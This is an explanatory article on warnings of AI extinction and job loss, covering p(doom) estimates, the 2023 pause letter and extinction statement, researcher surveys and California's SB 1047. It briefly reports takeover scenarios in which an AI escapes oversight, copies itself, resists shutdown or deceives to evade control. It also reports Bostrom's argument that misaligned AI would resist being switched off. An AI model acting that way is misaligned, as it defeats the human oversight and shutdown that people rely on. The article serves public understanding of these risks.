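# Warnings of AI catastrophe and mass unemployment: who makes them, who uses them, and what they change

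## What counts as an extreme claim about AI, and who makes such claims

Some people who build artificial intelligence say publicly that it could end human life or put a large share of workers out of a job. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Sixteen months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a possible future with a cure for cancer, annual growth of 10% and no budget deficit, but with a fifth of people out of work (Axios, 2025, *Behind the Curtain*).

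Both remarks are extreme-outcome scenarios, meaning public claims that AI could lead to human extinction, a comparable catastrophe, or unemployment far above anything in recent experience. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, which people might survive. Most extinction claims concern superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many also assume recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable models.

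Manufacturers seldom say that their product might kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. People tend to believe such a warning because the speaker knows the technology well and seems to be speaking against their own interest. But when the article appeared, Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and the warning may have appealed to investors because a technology dangerous enough to end the world must also be very powerful.

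The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best how it will affect the world. He cites the linguist Emily Bender's objection to how news coverage decided who counted as an expert. His complaint seems partly right, because an Anthropic researcher knows a great deal about how models behave in tests but has no special training in how armies, governments or labour markets would respond. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. This could be because learning about the research makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

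### Four forms of claim

Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. AI researchers call such a figure p(doom), a speaker's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a similar disaster. It is a degree of belief, since nobody can measure the frequency of something that has never happened. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%), Elon Musk, who owns xAI (about 20%), and Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, says 10% to 20%, but also says that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Surveys of larger groups give lower figures than the famous names do. Nolan cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent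 gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified loss of control over advanced systems.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are hard to compare because some speakers mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that time horizons and assumed conditions also differ, so two people who both say 10% may hold very different views.

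A person's estimate of the chance of human extinction is almost impossible to prove wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 99.9%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only about 1.1. If humanity is extinct, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. But others can check a forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament that did this with 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants in 2022 included domain experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records), and that the two groups did about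 equally well on the questions resolved by mid-2025. That record gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk by the end of the century.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues against using a single probability here because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, not randomness. He gives the example of a die when you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A star is certain on 1/6 of the faces and possible on 4/6, since any unseen face might have one. Asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you saw had a star. Lohn therefore splits an opinion into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe happens (C), certainty that it does not (N), and ignorance (I). In his examples, the stated probability is C divided by C plus N. A p(doom) of 25% can then come from C = 0.25 and N = 0.75,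 with no ignorance, or from C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, in which case the speaker has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule the catastrophe out. A policymaker who hears "25%" can't tell which of these opinions the speaker holds. Lohn also cites a study in which sceptics and worried participants differed 250-fold (0.1% against 25%), and he suspects that imprecise language explains some disagreements of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that the figures make speculation look more precise than it is. Defenders of forecasting answer that a stated number at least lets others track who turns out to be right.

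A dated forecast is easier to test. In May 2025 Amodei claimed that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. If official statistics show the American unemployment rate staying below 10% until May 2030, the forecast has failed. But the word "could" also allows the claim to be read as a statement of possibility, which no outcome contradicts. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's remark, likewise wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

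Conditional warnings say what will follow if people do or fail to do something. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei told the Council in September 2026 that AI, "if managed poorly," "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Such a warning is refuted only if the condition is met and no disaster follows. When governments act and nothing terrible happens, one person can credit the action and another can conclude that the danger was never there, and the outcome doesn't show which of them is right. "Managed poorly" has no test attached, so a speaker can decide afterwards whether the management was poor. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, was more specific. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". Researchers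 could in principle agree beforehand on what robust alignment would look like, though they haven't yet.

The last type is the narrative scenario, a chain of events told as a story. In one common version, an AI system escapes oversight, copies itself, resists attempts to shut it down, and attacks infrastructure or helps someone make a biological weapon. The 2025 Axios article told a story about work in which models keep improving, the government keeps quiet, workers pay no attention, and employers then replace people with software almost at once. No single observation refutes such a story, because it claims only that events might happen this way, but readers can test the individual steps. For instance, according to the Axios explainer, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The explainer adds that AI agents have since acted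 on their own in ways that resemble the early steps. Detail makes a story more persuasive but less probable. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all five happen only about a third of the time. But there may be many other routes to the same outcome, so showing that one story is unlikely does little to weaken the general claim. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) instead classifies the ways humanity might survive and derives rough estimates of p(doom) from them, so an optimist has to say which survival story they are relying on.

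Speakers switch between these forms, often within a paragraph. A newspaper can easily report "I'd say 10%" as "scientists expect", or present a story as a forecast.

### Who is speaking

Frontier developers and their staff are the most quoted source of warnings, and they disagree among themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. That same month, Amodei's head of economics at Anthropic, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and cautioned against "doomerism" in the same session, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA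 2026* (2026).

Campaigners for a slowdown believe the warnings and want governments to act on them. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes one such group, Irreplaceable, which in December 2026 began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Critics of present harms, including Bender, also distrust the companies, but want attention on what AI does to people now and regard the extinction story as the industry's own. Opponents of regulation include investors, some technology executives and much of the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed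 a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads that "we cannot ignore them because they are right".

AI developers disagree about both the technology's dangers and how to regulate it, though news coverage often describes just two sides, those who fear AI and want rules and those who like it and don't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours binding rules that would slow every company, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that relies largely on voluntary measures. Some developers have backed bills that others lobbied against. LeCun dismisses the extinction scenario, while Musk, who also builds AI, has spoken of "civilization destruction". Views don't divide neatly by party either. Steve Bannon, an official in Trump's first term,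 warned in 2025 that AI would eviscerate entry-level jobs for people under 30.

Critics make three recurring objections to the warnings. They argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now (the distraction argument). They also argue that warnings advertise the product, because a dangerous technology must be powerful (the sales-pitch argument); some critics call this "criti-hype". Finally, they argue that companies spread fear to obtain rules that burden their smaller rivals (the regulatory-capture argument).

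### Motive and truth

None of these objections bears directly on whether AI will kill people or take their jobs, because neither a speaker's sincerity nor a company's profit from a warning determines whether the warning is true. Amodei said in 2025 that when critics dismiss his warnings as hype, he asks them to consider "what if they're right?"

Motive does affect how much a listener should learn from the warning itself. If a chief executive would issue the same warning whether or not it was true, because it helps sales, hearing it should not change a listener's estimate of the risk, and the listener has to look for other evidence. There isn't much other evidence about extinction, which is why people argue so hard about sincerity. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said that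 executives express fear in private but soften their words for the press. If he is right, the sales-pitch argument is doubtful as an account of what these people believe, though their beliefs may still be false. Ball's criticism would still stand, because he thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. The same discount applies to an investor who calls the warnings nonsense and stands to lose money from regulation.

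### Warnings before 2023

The idea predates the AI companies. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself such an activity, he reasoned, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion"; the process behind it is now called recursive self-improvement. Good wanted such a machine built. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The fuller quotation on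 the reading site Bookmate includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Popular versions often drop this condition. *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, on organism.earth, omits it but includes his forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but not his argument about the mechanism, and both believers and sceptics have since made use of that distinction.

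In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known academic version of the worry, the book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more capable than people, with a goal its makers had specified badly, would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever the goal was. The physicist Stephen Hawking repeated the warning to much larger audiences, who treated him, in Ball's description, as something like a guru. Neither man sold AI, so the argument that such warnings are a sales pitch does not apply to them.

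The number behind the mass-unemployment scenario comes from Oxford, where Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Oxford Martin School (2019) calls theirs the first study to quantify that risk. Their wording was cautious; a presentation from the Technequality research project quotes them as saying that the jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". *Oops* (2022), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes the estimate as a prediction that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs within twenty years, and declares that after nine years this had not happened.

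The 47% has done badly as a forecast of job losses. *Behind the headline number* tested whether the risk scores could explain which American occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018, and advised readers not to rely on them. It found a particular weakness in the study's subjective labelling of some occupations as fully automatable. But employment figures can hardly refute the 47% as an estimate of what machines could technically do, because employers may keep people in jobs that software could perform. Frey has not backed down, and said in 2019 that dismissing the threat of automation gets the history wrong. The longer end of his time frame, two decades, has not yet passed.

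## The 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction

Warnings of human extinction reached front pages and government offices in the spring of 2023, through an open letter in March and a single sentence in May. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit that works mainly on existential risks, but its letter also raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. It described the labs as locked in an "out-of-control race", in a passage that Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reprints. If the labs would not pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a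 moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the early list included LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed. The institute began verifying new names only afterwards. The article also reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

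No frontier developer paused, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop the companies, because they were in a "race to the bottom". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A lab doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so a real pause would have needed a limit on something measurable, such as computing power.

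On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google after ten years so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had not signed the March letter because, he said, he had not wanted to criticise Google or its competitors in public while he was a Google employee. His warning is hard to explain as advertising, since he had just resigned from the firm that would benefit, though at 75 he was giving up less than a younger researcher would have.

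His name headed the list on the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May. The statement is 22 words long, according to AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023), and reads in part that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, and this time Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed too. Two weeks earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate to license powerful AI systems. *Statement on AI Extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a forum post announcing the statement, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but nobody from Meta's leadership had. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*,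 and this avoided the pause letter's problem with fake signatures.

The heads of the labs could sign in May because the statement didn't commit them to anything. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% can both agree that preventing it deserves priority. The statement also doesn't define what priority requires, so a government can claim to have met it by holding a meeting. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and to let experts who took them seriously see how many others did, and it succeeded. On the day of its release, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy.

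### The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The best-known objection was already two months old by then. The pause letter had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", by Mitchell, Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. On 31 March the four published a reply rejecting the campaign, and it became the standard source for the distraction argument. The idea was older. In 2022, one of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that the vivid stories in Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

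The argument starts from the harm that AI already does. In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the four authors call these harms "real and present" and attribute them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Hardly anyone on the other side disputes that such harms exist. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, listed malicious use and misinformation alongside extinction in his press release. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), a retrospective by one of the Future of Life Institute's leaders, begins its list of risks with misinformation.

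Critics also claim that the catastrophe is imaginary, or at least highly speculative. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the reply, in which the four authors complain of "fearmongering and AI hype" about "imagined" digital minds. They blame longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) reproduces the passage in which they link the institute to hopes of colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Longtermism may explain why the institute cares so much about extinction, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has reason to worry about a 5% chance that all of them die.

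The argument also assumes that attention is limited, so that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. In a June 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines, the editors of *Nature* likewise asked people to stop discussing tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee judged the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

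Warnings about extinction could plausibly take a minister's time away from AI's present harms, but they are less likely to reduce public concern about those harms. A voter who hears that AI could kill everyone may become more willing to regulate hiring software too. Some of the policies proposed for the two kinds of risk also overlap. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed them first.

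Some versions add that companies gain from the shift. Lennard's (2026) opinion piece for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that it makes no difference what the executives believe, because warnings of extinction conveniently let them avoid dealing with the damage AI is already doing. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

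Lennard's version has the advantage of not depending on anyone's sincerity, which outsiders can't check. But a story can be convenient for a company without having any effect, and her examples don't fit her case well. Opposition to data centres grew during three years in which prominent people kept warning of extinction, though it may have grown faster without those warnings.

### Three experiments with headlines

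Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings of extinction affect readers in three studies with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five about the harm AI does to society now, or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups.

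In Study 1, participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential harm, present harm and benefits. In Study 2 they rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in Study 3 they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument holds for readers, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for present harms. Their effects on those ratings were as follows, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

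| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

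Six of the seven effects run against the distraction argument, although only one of those is statistically significant, and Hoes and Gilardi suspected that the capability question conflated likelihood and impact. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2, which just misses significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It is the largest effect in the table, so it should not be dismissed. But Study 3 found no fall, and it had more participants, each of whom rated every statement rather than one per category as in Study 2. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 (0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. Extinction headlines might therefore still lower the perceived impact of present harms by up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but probably not by more.

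From the start, participants in Study 3 also thought AI was much more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and much more likely to do so. Similarly, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from tests of campaign messages that campaigns built on extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to draw much public attention away from these other concerns.

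The experiments tested whether people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. Critics often make a different claim, that extinction takes space, time and money away from such problems. A newspaper that puts an extinction story on its front page has to leave another story off, and a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. The experiments didn't test this kind of trade-off, because participants who read about extinction simply read five more headlines than the control group. Participants also read the headlines only once and answered soon afterwards, so the results can't show what years of such coverage do. Hoes's own summary, in a University of Zurich news release, is more modest than the paper's title: discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

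To test the claim about space and money, researchers would have to count hearings, articles and grants on each subject, then estimate what the counts would have been if nobody had warned of extinction. The estimate is difficult because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, raised interest in every kind of AI risk at once. Even if spending on present harms rose after 2023, the critics could reply that it would have risen further without the warnings.

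### Whether the signatories spoke for their field

People choose whether to sign an open letter, so even a long list of eminent signatories is weak evidence of what other researchers think. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. In the most quoted question, respondents were asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

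The median answer in 2023 was 5%, but answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a mean of 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. About two-thirds of the sample thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

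AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, but it had collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate everything that happened in 2025 and 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% for the same question, double the 2023 figure, and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

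The response rate is the main weakness. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. The 51% amounts to some 760 people, or just under 4% of those invited. This shows that belief in a substantial risk is common among published researchers, not just a few famous names, but it can't establish what share of the field holds it, because those who declined may have differed from those who answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and refused to take part because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. The bias could also run the other way. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from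 frontier developers, which publish less than they used to and employ some of the most worried researchers. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

Wording also matters. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts asked. It also asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the answers ought to be close, but in the latest edition they were 2042 and 2098. Researchers whose forecasts change by 56 years with the phrasing probably don't have firm views about the probability of extinction either.

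Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% put existential risk first. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) cautions that the team ran the survey in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

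The 3% and the 10% can both be right, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Similarly, when AI Impacts asked its own respondents about the next thirty years, 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The extinction question also has no time limit, so some people who answered 10% may have been thinking of the distant future.

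Many in the field therefore agreed with the signatories of the May 2023 statement that the risk is worth taking seriously, but the field's priorities looked more like those of Gebru and Bender. The field was evenly split over the pause letter's demand. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 what global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed, but the news site Cybernews had polled only 103 researchers, too few to show a change.

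Meanwhile, the survey numbers have begun to circulate without their uncertainty. Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers'. He suspects that the models mostly repeat what people have written, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Anyone who asks a chatbot about extinction may therefore conclude that the experts agree.

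### From the statement to Bletchley Park

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It lists what followed: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. These events also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and legislators would probably have held hearings on AI that year without the letter.

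The May statement's influence is easier to trace because politicians quoted it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This wording was weaker than the statement's warning of extinction, and the declaration was not binding. Several companies promised to let governments test new models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, and the participants asked Bengio to lead a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

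Some of the best evidence for the distraction argument comes from the Bletchley summit. It had a limited guest list and lasted two days, and Sunak devoted it to the most advanced models. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals protested in an open letter that he had shut out the people AI was already affecting. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

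President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is a counterexample, because it addressed severe risks without dropping present ones. He required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This gave officials the kind of measurable threshold that the pause letter lacked, though crossing it required a report, not a halt to training. The order's stated concerns were weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control by deception, and Biden based the reporting duty on a law about national defence. In the same document, he told federal agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers.

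The order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which also ended the reporting duty. The summits continued, but the hosts dropped "safety" from the name. Paris held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi held an AI Impact Summit a year later. In February 2025 Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security. The institute still tests frontier models, and Bengio's group still publishes its report.

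## How opponents of regulation answer the warnings

While Biden's reporting rule was in force, California came close to enacting a much stricter one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. Its opponents, including investors, start-ups and most of the large AI companies, warned that it would drive developers out of the state, stop companies from giving models away and help China overtake the United States.

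### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

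Before training such a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for dangerous capabilities. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who reported dangers to officials.

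Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage. It also covered deaths or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime, and other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

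This list does not include extinction. The legislators wrote only that future AI, without proper human control, "may also have the potential" to enable weapons of mass destruction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could accept that. Hinton and Bengio, who do warn of extinction, endorsed the bill. Wiener's case, however, rested on models that did not exist yet. He said in July 2024 that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, and that on current evidence many models below that level could not cause critical harm.

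The attorney general could seek the main penalty only when a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, on top of any damages. An earlier draft had allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm was imminent. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic asked for the change, which made the bill significantly less protective.

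### The claims against the bill

The campaign against SB 1047 came largely from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz set up a website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that Y Combinator organised a letter backed by more than 140 companies. The letter claimed that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software.

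The jail claim was false. The draft at that point required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied with a narrower and better argument. It said company officers would have to swear to vague judgements about the size of a risk, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. Legislators removed the perjury clause that month and left only civil liability for lying to the state.

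Opponents also said that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Nobody could guarantee that, but the draft at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or even practical certainty. According to Brookings, the misreading probably helped get the phrase removed. Its replacement, "reasonable care", is backed by centuries of case law but probably sets a lower standard.

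The claim that the bill would burden start-ups was at best half right. Andreessen Horowitz noted that some of its start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that the computing used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so a limit of 10^26 operations would soon catch many companies. But the bill covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million to train, and few people would picture a start-up spending that much on one training run. The legislature had added this condition because computing gets cheaper. A state agency could later change the number of operations but not remove the minimum cost, which would rise with inflation. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. In the final text, only those who did the original training or the expensive fine-tuning had a developer's duties.

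Opponents' strongest argument was about open models, which companies publish so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would put an end to open models, since a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the requirement wouldn't cover such copies, but one clause still referred to "a covered model" without limiting it to models the developer controls. The final version added that limit.

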